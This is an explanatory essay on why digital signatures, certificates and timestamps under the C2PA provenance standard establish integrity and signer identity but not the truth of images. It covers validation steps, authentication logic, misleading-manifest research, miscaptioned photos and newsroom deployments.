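# Why signatures and timestamps do not by themselves make content trustworthy

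## What a digital signature, a certificate and a timestamp prove

A digital signature is a short value computed from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Web browsers, banks and software publishers have used signatures for decades to detect tampering and to identify who is at the other end of a connection. To create a trusted timestamp, a server signs a file's fingerprint together with the time it received the fingerprint. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations now attach signatures and timestamps to photographs, videos and documents, largely because editing tools and generative AI have made convincing fakes easy to produce.

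The main standard for doing so comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that released version 1.0 in December 2021. Under the standard, a camera or editing program attaches to a file a signed record of what made it, when, and what edits followed. Engineers call this record a manifest, but C2PA prefers the term "Content Credential" for general audiences. Version 2.3 of the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), dates from January 2026, and the explainer for version 2.4 describes the same basic structure.

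A file has integrity if its bytes have not changed since signing. Its provenance is the recorded history of who or what made it and edited it. It is authentic if it is what its publisher presents it as, for example a real photograph of the flood in the headline. Cryptography can establish integrity, and it can protect a record of provenance from later changes. Authenticity in this everyday sense is a different matter, and C2PA concedes in the 2.4 explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true. (The same explainer defines "authenticity" more narrowly, as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. Most people would call that integrity, so the word needs some care in C2PA's documents.)

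### Hashing the photograph

A press photographer's picture of a flooded pier, pier.jpg, might be stored as a string of two million bytes. A hash function turns a string of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, one of three hash functions that C2PA allows, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

Anyone who runs SHA-256 on pier.jpg gets the same 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file changes, on average, half of the 256 output bits. There are only about 10^77 possible hashes and no limit on the number of possible files, so different files with the same hash must exist. But nobody knows a practical way to find two such files, so the hash can be used in place of the file.

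Suppose the photographer reads the 64 characters of the hash to an editor over the phone, and the editor's copy of pier.jpg produces the same characters. The editor now knows that the two copies are identical, byte for byte. If the hash had arrived in the same email as the photograph, it would have been much weaker evidence, because anyone able to swap the photograph in transit could have swapped the hash too.

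A hash also depends on a file's exact bytes. If the editor saves the photograph again at slightly lower quality, it looks the same on screen but has a completely different hash. C2PA calls a hash of this kind a hard binding because it ties a manifest to exactly one file. C2PA also has soft bindings, such as invisible watermarks, for recognising resized or re-encoded versions, but it forbids using them in place of a hard binding.

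### Signing the hash

The phone call worked because the editor recognised the photographer's voice. A signature replaces the voice with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone.

A toy version of RSA, one of the schemes that C2PA permits, shows how the pair works. Let the public key be the two numbers 33 and 3, let the private key be 7, and suppose the hash of pier.jpg is just 5. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

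5^7 mod 33 = 14

So 14 is the signature. The verifier, who knows only 33 and 3, computes

14^3 mod 33 = 5

and then hashes the photograph. If that hash is also 5, the signature is good. If someone has painted out a lifeboat and the hash is now 6, the numbers disagree and the check fails. To sign the altered picture, a forger would need the 7, and getting it from the public key means factoring 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy here. C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, which means a number of some 617 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one that long. (Real RSA signatures also mix random padding into the hash first. C2PA permits two families of elliptic-curve signatures as well; the mathematics differs, but the signer and the verifier each do the same job.)

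At this point the verifier knows that the private key was used to sign a file with this hash and that the file has not changed since. The verifier does not know whose key it is, because nothing in the arithmetic connects the numbers 33 and 3 to a photographer, a camera or a newspaper.

### Certificates and trust lists

A certificate links a public key to a name. To issue one, a certification authority checks that the applicant controls the key, then signs a small document containing the applicant's name, the public key, start and end dates, and the key's permitted uses. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the same format used to secure websites.

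Suppose the photographer's camera is an L1, made by an imaginary company called Lumen, and has a certificate in the name "Lumen L1". The verifier uses the public key in that certificate to check the signature on the photograph. The certificate is also signed, so the verifier checks that signature with the authority's public key. The authority's certificate may come from another authority, and so on up to a root certificate, where the checking stops because the verifier's software already has a copy of it. C2PA requires the signer to supply every certificate in this chain except the root.

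Whether the name on a certificate can be trusted therefore depends on which roots the software accepts. Anyone can create a root in a few minutes and use it to issue a certificate in the name of a famous news agency, and every signature in the resulting chain will be valid. To guard against this, a validator (the software that checks a manifest) uses a trust list, which is the set of roots it treats as starting points. C2PA compares its trust list to the ones that come with web browsers and PDF viewers. Companies can be recognised under the list by having C2PA accredit their products. A separate list covers the authorities that issue timestamps, and C2PA (2025) places it under the same Conformance Program.

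Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's default trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, so the name a verifier sees is usually that of a product. The identity of people and organisations is outside the core standard, but extensions cover it, and so can other trust lists, such as one from the press-standards body IPTC. Users can also change what the software trusts. C2PA recommends that validators let users add their own roots, and it permits a personal "address book" of individual certificates, which must start out empty. Two validators with different settings can therefore reach different verdicts on the same unaltered file.

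A certificate also limits what its key can be used for. It may authorise signing manifests or signing timestamps, but a validator must reject a certificate that authorises both. A thief who extracts the key from a Lumen camera can sign photographs as "Lumen L1" but cannot use that key to issue timestamps for them.

Once the chain is complete, the verifier knows that an authority on the list vouched for the link between this key and the name "Lumen L1". The verifier cannot tell from the chain whether the key has since leaked, which is why authorities can revoke a certificate before its end date.

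### The timestamp exchange

Certificates typically expire long before people lose interest in a photograph. To judge years later whether a signature was made while its certificate was valid, a verifier needs a date that the signer could not have made up. The camera's clock cannot provide that date, because whoever controls the camera can set it.

The standard remedy is an internet protocol called RFC 3161, which brings in a third party, the timestamp authority. The exchange is short:

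1. The requesting device hashes the data that needs a date, and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function. The data itself stays on the device.
2. The authority reads its own clock, puts the hash and the time into one structure, and signs that structure with its own private key.
3. The authority returns the signed structure, the timestamp token, along with its certificate chain.
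4. The device stores the token with the file.

A verifier can check the token later without contacting the authority. The verifier hashes the data again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature. The authority's certificate must chain to a root on the timestamp list, and the time in the token must fall between that certificate's start and end dates. If these checks pass, a token dated 14:07 UTC on 3 March 2026 shows that the data existed by then, but not how long it had already existed. The authority received only a hash, so it could not tell what kind of content it was timestamping.

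C2PA timestamps the signature on the manifest, not the photograph. It describes the purpose as proving that the signature existed at a certain time, which is what a validator needs to know once the certificate has expired. If Lumen's certificate expires at the end of 2027, a validator in 2035 checks the certificate against the date in the token, March 2026, and finds that it was valid then. Without a token, the validator can use only the current date, so the manifest stops being valid on the day the certificate expires.

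Timestamps are optional. C2PA asks for one "if possible", since a camera may have no network connection. A program can add the token later through an update manifest, which adds to the record without changing the picture. The camera can also record its own clock reading as a "claimed time of signing", but that reading is not used to determine whether the certificate was in date.

### How a manifest fits together

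Taking a photograph is also the worked example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, and it shows how the parts combine. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a set of assertions, each of them one statement about the file. For pier.jpg they might be:

- an action, "created", with a note that the source was a camera. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest has to state whether the file is new or whether a program opened an existing one for editing;
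- metadata such as the camera model and the lens;
- a thumbnail;
- the SHA-256 hash of the file.

The manifest normally sits inside the JPEG, and a hash cannot cover the region that will contain the hash itself. So the camera leaves those bytes out of the calculation and records their location as the exclusion range.

Next the camera hashes every assertion and gathers the hashes in a list called the claim, which also names the software that produced it. The camera signs the claim. Then it obtains a timestamp for the signature. Written out in order:

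```
file hash        = SHA-256( pier.jpg, minus the manifest )
assertion hashes = SHA-256( each assertion; one contains the file hash )
claim            = assertion hashes + name of the signing software
signature        = Sign( camera's private key, claim )
timestamp        = Sign( authority's private key, hash of signature + time )
```

One signature thus protects everything above it. Suppose a forger paints out the lifeboat. The file hash no longer matches. The forger can write the new file hash into the assertion, but then the hash of the assertion no longer matches the claim. Correcting the claim breaks the signature. The remaining option is to sign the new claim with a different key, and then the name in the certificate changes, or the chain ends at a root that is not on the trust list. (The forger can also delete the manifest altogether, which leaves an ordinary JPEG with no record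 at all.)

The claim lists its assertions in two groups, "created" and "gathered", and C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. Gathered assertions come from somewhere else, such as a person who typed them in. If the photographer enters the caption "Flooding at the north pier", the manifest can include it as a gathered assertion. The signature then protects the caption from alteration as it does the rest, but Lumen does not vouch for the caption's accuracy. Similarly, the file hash may well cover a GPS position in the JPEG's ordinary metadata, but under C2PA the signer is responsible for the position's accuracy only if the signer has also copied it into a created assertion.

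When a picture editor opens pier.jpg in a compatible program, crops it and saves it, the program writes a new manifest with a new hash and signs it with its own key. It keeps the camera's manifest as a record of an "ingredient". Readers of the cropped version can still check the signature on the camera's claim, but not the camera's file hash, because they do not have the original bytes. The editing program checked that hash when it opened the photograph, so for the step from camera to crop, readers rely on the program to have checked properly and recorded what it found.

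### What a validator checks

C2PA lists the phases of validation "in no particular order", though some of them depend on others. The timestamp has to come before the trust list, because an entry on the list can have start and end dates of its own, and the validator needs to know which date to hold against them. One workable sequence for pier.jpg looks like this:

1. Find the manifest. A file can carry several, one for each stage of editing, and the last is the active one.
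2. Read the claim, and confirm that the required fields are present and the algorithms are on the permitted list.
3. Check the timestamp token. A faulty token does not sink the manifest; the validator notes the fault, ignores the token and uses the current time.
4. Follow the signer's certificate up to a root on the trust list.
5. Check the signature on the claim with the public key in that certificate.
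6. Confirm that the certificate was in date at the time from step 3, and look for any sign of revocation.
7. Hash each assertion and compare the results with the claim. Confirm that there is exactly one hard binding and a "created" or "opened" action, and repeat the relevant checks for any ingredients.
8. Hash the file, minus the exclusion range, and compare the result with the hard binding.

A mismatch at step 8 can mean that someone altered the photograph or that the validator found a manifest belonging to another file. C2PA treats the two cases alike because the validator cannot distinguish them.

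The results place a manifest in one of three states. It is Well-Formed if its structure follows the rules. It is Valid if, in addition, the signature checks out and the certificate was in date with no revocation on record. It is Trusted if, on top of that, the certificate leads to the trust list. The photograph itself counts as a "Valid asset" when the file hash matches and the manifest is either Valid or Trusted. By these definitions a photograph with a signature from a complete unknown could be a Valid asset, which is not what most people would take the word to mean. (The text is not quite consistent here. In the chapter on validation C2PA requires the validator to reject a claim whose certificate does not lead to the list, which seems to leave little room for a manifest that is Valid but not Trusted.)

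None of the eight steps involves looking at the picture. C2PA's trust model covers only the signer's identity. It leaves the viewer to decide whether the assertions are true, using that identity and whatever else is available.

| Check | What passing it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash matches | The bytes under the hash are the ones the manifest describes | Who made the file; anything in the exclusion range |
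| Assertion hashes match the claim | The assertions are the ones the signer signed | Whether any of them is true |
| Signature on the claim verifies | Someone with access to the private key signed this claim | Who that was, and whether they had a right to the key |
| Certificate leads to the trust list | A listed authority tied the key to this name, usually a product's | Who was using the product, and what was in front of the lens |
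| Timestamp verifies | The signature existed by the time in the token | How much earlier the photograph, or the event in it, took place |
| Certificate in date, no revocation found | The authority's backing had not lapsed, and the validator found no withdrawal | Whether someone had stolen the key without the authority noticing |

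## Why a valid signature does not make a claim true

Suppose that pier.jpg passes every check, and a newspaper prints it under the headline "Sea wall fails at north pier". To get from the valid signature to the headline, a reader has to accept six things:

1. The bytes have not changed since someone signed them.
2. This particular private key produced the signature.
3. The party named in the certificate, here the Lumen L1, controlled that key.
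4. The camera saw what it signed, meaning that light from a real scene reached its sensor.
5. The assertions in the manifest are true.
6. The picture and its assertions support the conclusion that the newspaper draws from them.

Cryptography establishes the first two. To accept who controls the key, a reader has to trust an authority and assume that nobody has stolen the key. Evidence of what the camera recorded depends on its hardware, which people can sometimes fool, for example by pointing the camera at a screen. The assertions are only as reliable as the software or person that supplied them. Checking the headline requires knowledge of walls and tides that no manifest contains, since a very high tide could flood the pier without damaging the wall.

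A reader who is 95% sure of each of the last four items, and treats them as independent, should be only about 81% sure of all four together (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). If any of them is false, the signature is no longer a reason to believe the headline, but the headline may still be true. For example, the wall may really have failed even if the photograph is fake.

Almost everyone accepts that a valid signature does not make a claim true, but people disagree about how much a signature is worth as a result. C2PA itself leaves viewers to judge whether the assertions are true. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to verify images and video, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture occurred. They recommend treating a file's origin, factual truth, attribution and permission for use separately,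 because each needs different evidence.

### From "Q said X" to "X"

Computer scientists had a formal account of this gap long before C2PA existed. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, wanted to check the protocols by which computers on a network satisfy themselves about each other's identity. Their logic tracks what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. Three of its rules matter here. In the wordier notation that Burrows and colleagues used for the journal version of 1990, lightly adapted for signatures, they are:

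```
Message meaning
  P believes that K is Q's public key
  P sees X signed with the matching private key
  =>  P believes that Q said X

Nonce verification
  P believes that X is fresh
  P believes that Q said X
  =>  P believes that Q believes X

Jurisdiction
  P believes that Q controls X
  P believes that Q believes X
  =>  P believes X
```

Q "said" X if Q at some time sent a message containing X. X is "fresh" if nobody sent it before the current exchange began. A nonce is a value that someone makes up to be fresh, such as a number used only once. Q "controls" X if Q is an authority on X and others should trust Q about it. To "believe" X is to be entitled to act as though X is true, so the word can apply to a computer or a camera without implying that it has thoughts.

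Now let E be a picture editor, L the signer named "Lumen L1", K the public key in the certificate, and X some statement in the manifest. The editor can reason as follows:

```
1. E believes that K is L's public key     assumption
2. E sees X signed with the private key    signature check
3. E believes that L said X                message meaning, 1 and 2
4. E believes that X is fresh              assumption
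5. E believes that L believes X            nonce verification, 3 and 4
6. E believes that L controls X            assumption
7. E believes X                            jurisdiction, 5 and 6
```

The signature check provides line 2. From lines 1 and 2, the editor can conclude "L said X". To conclude X, the editor also needs line 6, which says that L is reliable on this subject, and this is exactly what a sceptic would want proved. The editor could accept line 6 because someone else has signed a statement vouching for L, but would then have to assume that this other person is an authority on L. At some point the editor has to make an assumption that the cryptography does not establish.

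Line 1 depends on the same kind of reasoning. The editor believes that K is L's key because a certification authority signed a statement that it is, and the editor assumes the authority has jurisdiction over such statements. A trust list is thus a list of jurisdiction assumptions that someone has made for the user. In the logic, "K is L's public key" also includes the condition that nobody except L and those L trusts will ever discover the private key. If a thief has the private key, line 1 is false, so the derivation cannot rely on it, even though the signature still verifies.

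Line 4 is awkward for photographs. Protocol designers want freshness to defeat replays, in which an intruder records a message and sends it again. A photograph may be months old when it reaches the editor, who can then conclude only that L once said X. That may be enough for an archive, but it is not enough for breaking news, where passing off an old picture as new is more or less a replay.

To get from "said" to "believes", Burrows and colleagues assume that whoever says X believes it. They deal only with intruders who interfere from outside, not with untrustworthy participants. This assumption is reasonable for two servers that want to agree on a key, but harder to justify for publishers. A publisher may lie, or may believe a claim and be wrong, and no signature scheme prevents either.

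Much also depends on what X states. If X is "an L1 camera made this file", the editor may well accept Lumen as an authority, since Lumen designed the camera to record that fact. If X is "this is the north pier", the camera might have a satellite position, but it cannot recognise a pier. If X is "the sea wall failed", the camera has no basis for the claim. For a gathered assertion, such as the photographer's caption, even "L said X" would be too strong.

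The logic is old and was not designed with photographs in mind. Abadi and Tuttle gave it a new semantics in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* because it had "created some confusion". The derivation above needs only the ordinary distinction between establishing who made a statement and establishing that it is true, so it does not depend on the finer points of belief.

### How far a signature should move a reader

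Most editors would treat a valid signature as evidence of some strength, rather than accept or reject the signer's authority outright. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strong that evidence is. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that half of the photographic claims reaching an editor come from honest publishers and are true, while the other half come from deceivers and are false. Suppose also that 60% of the honest publishers sign their files, and that a share d of the deceivers manage to attach a valid signature. Then

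P(true | signed) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × d) = 0.6 / (0.6 + d)

| Share of deceivers who sign (d) | Probability that a signed claim is true | Probability that an unsigned claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 29% |
| 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

The signature is mathematically as strong in all three rows, but a deceiver can get one more easily in some than in others. If 3% of false claims are signed, a signature is 20 times as common among true claims, and the editor has good reason to take notice. If 60% of false claims are signed, a signature is equally common among true and false claims, and the editor should ignore it.

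The share of honest publishers who sign matters just as much. If only 6% of them signed and 3% of deceivers still managed to, a signed claim would be true 67% of the time, the same as in the middle row. So does the probability that the claim is true before considering the signature. For an anonymous picture from a war zone, an editor might start at 10% instead of 50%. A signature that is 20 times as common among true claims as among false ones then raises the probability to 69%, while one that is twice as common raises it only to 18%.

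The example leaves out honest mistakes, which would slightly lower all the figures for signed claims. It also doesn't settle what the editor should do with the answer. Jia and colleagues argue that this should depend on the consequences of being wrong, and that evidence good enough to move a file up the queue for review may be far too weak for a public accusation. A probability of 67% could justify a phone call to the photographer but would be a poor basis for a front-page story.

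### A valid manifest with a misleading history

A deceiver can get a valid signature by using the signing tools normally and leaving something out. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, using AI-generated images that carried an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that the right software can read. Some AI companies add such watermarks to identify their generators' output.

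C2PA validation and watermark detection are separate checks, and neither uses the other's data. A file can therefore pass both with a valid manifest that presents it as human work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues call this an Integrity Clash.

Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, with its built-in watermark switched off. They then added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, which hides 256 bits in each picture. The detector reads the bits back and counts how many are right. An unmarked picture should score about 50% by chance, so the researchers set the detection threshold at 75%.

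Nemecek and colleagues then signed copies with two different manifests. The accurate one listed the action "created", named Stable Diffusion XL as the software, and gave the source type as AI-generated media. The misleading one listed the action "edited", named the software as "PhotoEditor/2.0", and had no source type. They describe the difference as the omission of a single field, which C2PA's specification permits, but the misleading manifest also has a different action and program name. A strict validator might also flag the misleading manifest because, as printed, it has neither the "created" nor the "opened" action that C2PA requires, though a forger could easily add one.

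All 500 misleading copies had a cryptographically valid manifest and a readable watermark, with 99.9% of the watermark's bits correct on average. The team also submitted three versions of one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website. The site reported no credential for the version without a manifest. It identified the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated, but showed the version with the misleading manifest as human-edited, with no mention of AI.

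The remedy that Nemecek and colleagues propose is to run both checks and compare the results. If a file has a valid manifest that does not disclose AI generation, and the detector finds an AI watermark, the software raises an alarm. They tried this on 3,500 images, made up of the original 500 in seven versions:

- no watermark and no manifest;
- a watermark only;
- a watermark and the honest manifest;
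- a watermark and the misleading manifest;
- the same misleading combination after JPEG compression, after a 10% crop, and after a simulated screenshot, with the signature added last.

The joint check put all 3,500 in the right category, but the task was easy. No watermarked image scored below 90%, even after cropping, while the unmarked ones averaged 50%, and nobody in the experiment tried to remove a watermark.

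A determined forger would try to remove the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. Without the watermark, nothing contradicts the valid manifest, so the joint check labels the picture "Authenticated Content". The same happens if the generator never added a watermark, and in a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which Nemecek and colleagues also cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Other researchers have transplanted watermarks from one picture to another, so a forger could presumably make the check flag a genuine photograph. The check would probably still catch a good deal of careless misuse, and it needs only existing tools.

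Another important limit of the experiment is that the team signed everything with a certificate it had issued to itself, so the Verify website showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning but not the contradiction. That seems right, but they did not test it. A forger using an accredited editing program may also not be free to invent a name such as "PhotoEditor/2.0", because the software writes the manifest.

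They describe a simpler route, also untested, for that case. Someone opens an AI-generated image in a program such as Photoshop, makes a small edit and exports it with a valid credential. C2PA does not require the program to look for a watermark first. Every assertion in the resulting manifest could then be true: a person did open a file and did edit it. The error would come from a reader who took "edited by a human" to mean "photographed by a human". (The experiment also covered only one watermark and only still images, and the team controlled both the signing and the detection.)

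### Real photographs with false captions

It takes even less effort to mislead people with a real photograph. On 1 March 2026 an X user linked a video of a large explosion to the war in Iran. PolitiFact identified it as footage of a 2015 accident at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. If a camera had signed the video in 2015, the signature could still have verified in 2026, as long as nobody had re-encoded the file. The false claim was in the text of the post, which a signature on the video does not cover.

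In the Bayesian example, a signature was worthless as evidence once 60% of deceivers could sign. Miscaptioning can have the same effect without the deceiver signing anything. If 60% of honest photographs are signed, and deceivers pick honest photographs at random to reuse with false captions, about 60% of the miscaptioned photographs will have valid signatures.

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a project by Google and several fact-checking groups, is the largest survey of the practice. Over two years, 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact-checks. About 80% of the recent claims relied on an image, a video or a recording. The raters classified images as altered or synthetic content, false context, or text that states the false claim. False context was the most common type at every point with enough data, up to the end of the study in November 2023. One post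 presented a figurine of a chickadee as the smallest bird in the world. Another presented a petrol station's price sign, which was in test mode, as evidence of real prices.

It is hard to put a single number on this. The abstract of *AMMeBa* attributes a majority to "simple" methods, "particularly context manipulations", which could include more than false captions. *COVE* (2025), a paper on detecting out-of-context images, cites the same data to put the figure at more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023.

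Signatures could help with most of the false-context cases in the survey, because the misleading words were overlaid on the image itself. Adding text changes the file's hash, so the deceiver would have to post the picture without a valid credential or add the words in a program that records the edit. I would need to lower my 60% estimate for those cases, since it fits only captions outside the file.

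A signed record can also help expose false captions about a date or place. A trusted timestamp from 2015 would have shown that the Tianjin video was older than the war it supposedly depicted, and a reliable location record would have placed it in China. Dufour and colleagues also list lies about who or what is in the picture and about the circumstances, such as a celebration presented as a riot. A camera's record of time and place does not help expose those lies, and it would not have exposed the figurine or the price sign.

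AI-generated images have become much more common since that survey ended. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collected claims from 104 fact-checking organisations and found that more than 25% of them featured AI-generated media by the last quarter of 2025, while the share of unaltered media fell. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a report from a European network of fact-checkers, gives a lower figure of 15% (210 of 1,361 articles) for June 2026 and does not count false captions separately.

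Where recent sources count both, false context still tends to lead:

- ISOC-IL's *Ballistic Fakes*, a study by the Israel Internet Association, covered 592 fact-checks of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, more than 70% of the false content was real material out of context, and about a fifth was AI-generated.
- Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, counted at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images early in the 2026 conflict in the Middle East.
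- ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) has 1,124 cases of old or out-of-context media among 3,876 claims from the first five months of 2026, against 744 AI-generated images and videos. This is the weakest of the three, because an AI model did the sorting and the sample depended on search terms.

Wars may be unusual, since there is so much old footage of explosions to reuse. Accounts of the 2025 war also differ. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, calls it the first major conflict in which generative AI played a central role in shaping public perception. All these figures also describe what fact-checkers chose to check, which may differ from what people see. Still, false captions on real pictures are clearly a large part of the problem, and probably still the largest part for images and video.

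In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel and colleagues rate whether a picture is authentic separately from whether the claim puts it in the right context. The overall verdict on a claim depends on context, truth and missing information, but not directly on authenticity. An AI-generated picture can pass if someone honestly presents it as AI-generated, while a genuine photograph with a false caption fails.

### Staged scenes

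A caption's date and place can be correct even when the scene is staged. Someone could soak the north pier with a fire hose, photograph it with an L1 and publish the result as a flood. The bytes would be intact, the key would be Lumen's, and the camera would have recorded a real pier. Every assertion about the camera, the time and the position could be true, but the claim that the pier had flooded would be false.

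The 1967 Patterson–Gimlin film, which supposedly shows Bigfoot walking beside a river in California, is a well-known case of suspected staging. Dufour and colleagues mention it as an early example of media manipulation and note that experts regard it as a hoax, though people still dispute this. A signature from the camera could have shown that nobody had retouched the footage, but not whether the figure was an animal or a person in a costume.

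Neither *AMMeBa* nor *VeriTaS* has a separate category for staging. A staged scene would probably count as false context in both, so their figures don't measure how common staging is.

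## The case for signed provenance as a record of who vouches

The people who build C2PA accept that a signature cannot settle what happened at the north pier. In its explainer, C2PA writes that the standard "is not a cure-all for misinformation" and describes it as a complement to fact-checking, media literacy and forensic analysis. They make the narrower claim that signing helps readers know whose word they are taking. Online, readers often don't know, because anyone can copy a logo or crop out a byline. A signed record gives them a name that is hard to fake and a history that nobody can change without detection. In the terms of the authentication logic, supporters promise "Q said X" and leave readers to decide whether Q is an authority on X.

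Under C2PA, the last signer takes responsibility for everything that happened to the file earlier, recorded or not, much as an editor does for a printed page. Suppose someone crops pier.jpg in a program that doesn't support the standard, so no manifest records the crop. If a newsroom then opens the cropped file in a program that does support it and signs the result, C2PA treats the newsroom as implicitly vouching for the crop too.

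### What signers and readers gain

In April 2022 a video with the BBC's logo and watermark blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in the Donbas. The BBC had not made it. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told the broadcasting trade body IBC that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". A forger can copy the BBC's logo, but needs its private key to produce a BBC signature.

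For this to help, a validator has to know which key is the BBC's. *Media Provenance* describes a list of verified news publishers, maintained by the press-standards body IPTC, that serves this purpose. A publisher applies, IPTC verifies its identity, and a certification authority issues the certificate. IPTC vouches only for the publisher's identity, and explicitly not for the truth of what it publishes. The first participants included the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, and IPTC reports that France Télévisions now signs its daily news broadcasts.

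Signed records also let an honest publisher disclose its edits. To demonstrate this, CBC/Radio-Canada produced a video about an IPTC conference in Toronto in April 2026. According to IPTC, the crew shot it with a Sony camera that supports C2PA and edited it in Adobe Premiere, adding an AI-generated clip that Adobe's Firefly had signed. CBC/Radio-Canada then signed the finished video as publisher. A viewer can see that the video contains synthetic material and who decided to include it.

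AI companies can label their own output in the same way, using the source-type field that Nemecek and colleagues left out of their misleading manifest. The label won't stop anyone who wants to deceive, but where it is present, people can read it instead of guessing from appearance. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports on 31,734 checks made with an image checker from the Japanese company Uravation. Based on appearance, the checker rated only 39.9% of the images with a record of AI generation as highly likely to be AI-generated. These figures come from one company's tool, so other detectors may do much better.

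### Defending genuine footage

AI generators and detectors can also help people dismiss real evidence. Someone embarrassed by a photograph can use an AI generator to make a similar picture from it, then publish a detector's correct verdict that the new picture is synthetic. Onlookers may then doubt the original. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe this trick in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft staff, and call a digital signature on the original the "only trustable protection" against claims that real media is fake.

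A signature doesn't seem to be the only way to rebut a claim that a real photograph is fake, since a second photographer's pictures of the same event can also do so. But a signature works even when there is only one photograph. If an L1 camera signed pier.jpg at the moment of capture, a denier can no longer simply dismiss it as AI. The denier has to claim that someone stole the key, fooled the camera or staged the scene, and investigators can look into each of those claims.

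Detectors offer a weaker defence. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on familiar generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and they cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70%. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, argues that "proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake" (Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*). That is plausible for a newsroom with the right cameras. But signing doesn't help with the large stock of genuine footage that nobody signed at the time, whereas a detector can at least examine any file.

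### A broadcaster in wartime

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, has put much of this case into practice with a system that is in beta for photographs on its website. Audio and video will follow. The trade site CEETV carried the launch announcement in July 2026. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras that support C2PA and for services to transfer and process the pictures securely.

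Suspilne says that the camera records a photograph's origin when it takes the picture, and that editorial systems preserve that record until publication. Suspilne uses one certificate to sign the data about origin and edits, and another, under a separate identity standard, to name itself as the picture's publisher. Readers click a "cr" mark to see the result. In CEETV's *BBC* (2026), a statement about the project, the BBC's charity and research department compare it to a nutrition label. The comparison fits because a nutrition label lists what went into the food, but people must still decide for themselves whether to eat it.

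Suspilne sometimes promises more than signed provenance can deliver. One of its developers says readers shouldn't need to understand cryptography "to know whether an image can be trusted", and that algorithms under editorial supervision will do the work for them. The algorithms can confirm that Suspilne published the picture, but trust in it has to come from Suspilne's editors and their reputation.

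Two cameras are also too few to cover a war for a national network of television and radio stations, and they can't sign videos that witnesses shoot on their phones. Suspilne can sign those videos as their publisher, but the signed history then begins in the newsroom. The announcement contains no evidence on whether the mark has changed what audiences believe.

In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a column on the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's provenance summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, 小寺 (2026) argues that the purpose of C2PA has more or less reversed. People once hoped it would expose fakes, but the practical problem now is how to sign real content. Broadcasters want an unbroken record from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, and they are a long way from having one. For example, Premiere supports C2PA, but specialist news-editing programs don't. 小寺 advises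 broadcasters to measure, among other things, how many credentials survive their own workflow.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so Young and colleagues are not neutral, but they are unusually specific about when a validator should be confident. In their example, a service generates an image online, gives it an invisible watermark containing a reference number, and signs a manifest. The service keeps a copy of the manifest in a database and also stores a "soft hash", which they call a fingerprint. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint is designed to stay the same when someone makes small changes to the image.

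A validator later receives a copy of the image. There are three possible results for the attached manifest: its hash matches the file, its hash doesn't match, or there is no manifest. The watermark and the fingerprint have five each, because either may lead to a stored manifest that matches, to one that doesn't, or to one that is missing from the database, and the check itself may fail or find nothing. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations, which they describe as illustrative rather than exhaustive. Twenty of them give high confidence, and there are only two ways to get there:

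1. The attached manifest is valid, its signer is on the trust list, and its hash matches the file. This accounts for 16 of the 20. The validator can stop at this point, whatever the other two checks would show.
2. The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match. This accounts for the other four.

The second route can work because deleting only the manifest leaves the file hash unchanged. The table shows what happens to various copies of one image.

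| What happened to the copy | What the validator finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The attached manifest matches | High |
| Someone deleted the manifest only | The watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches | High |
| Someone swapped in a manifest from another file | The attached manifest fails, but the stored one matches | High |
| A website recompressed the image and dropped the manifest | The watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't match | Low |
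| The watermark was lost as well | Only the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest, which doesn't match | Lowest |

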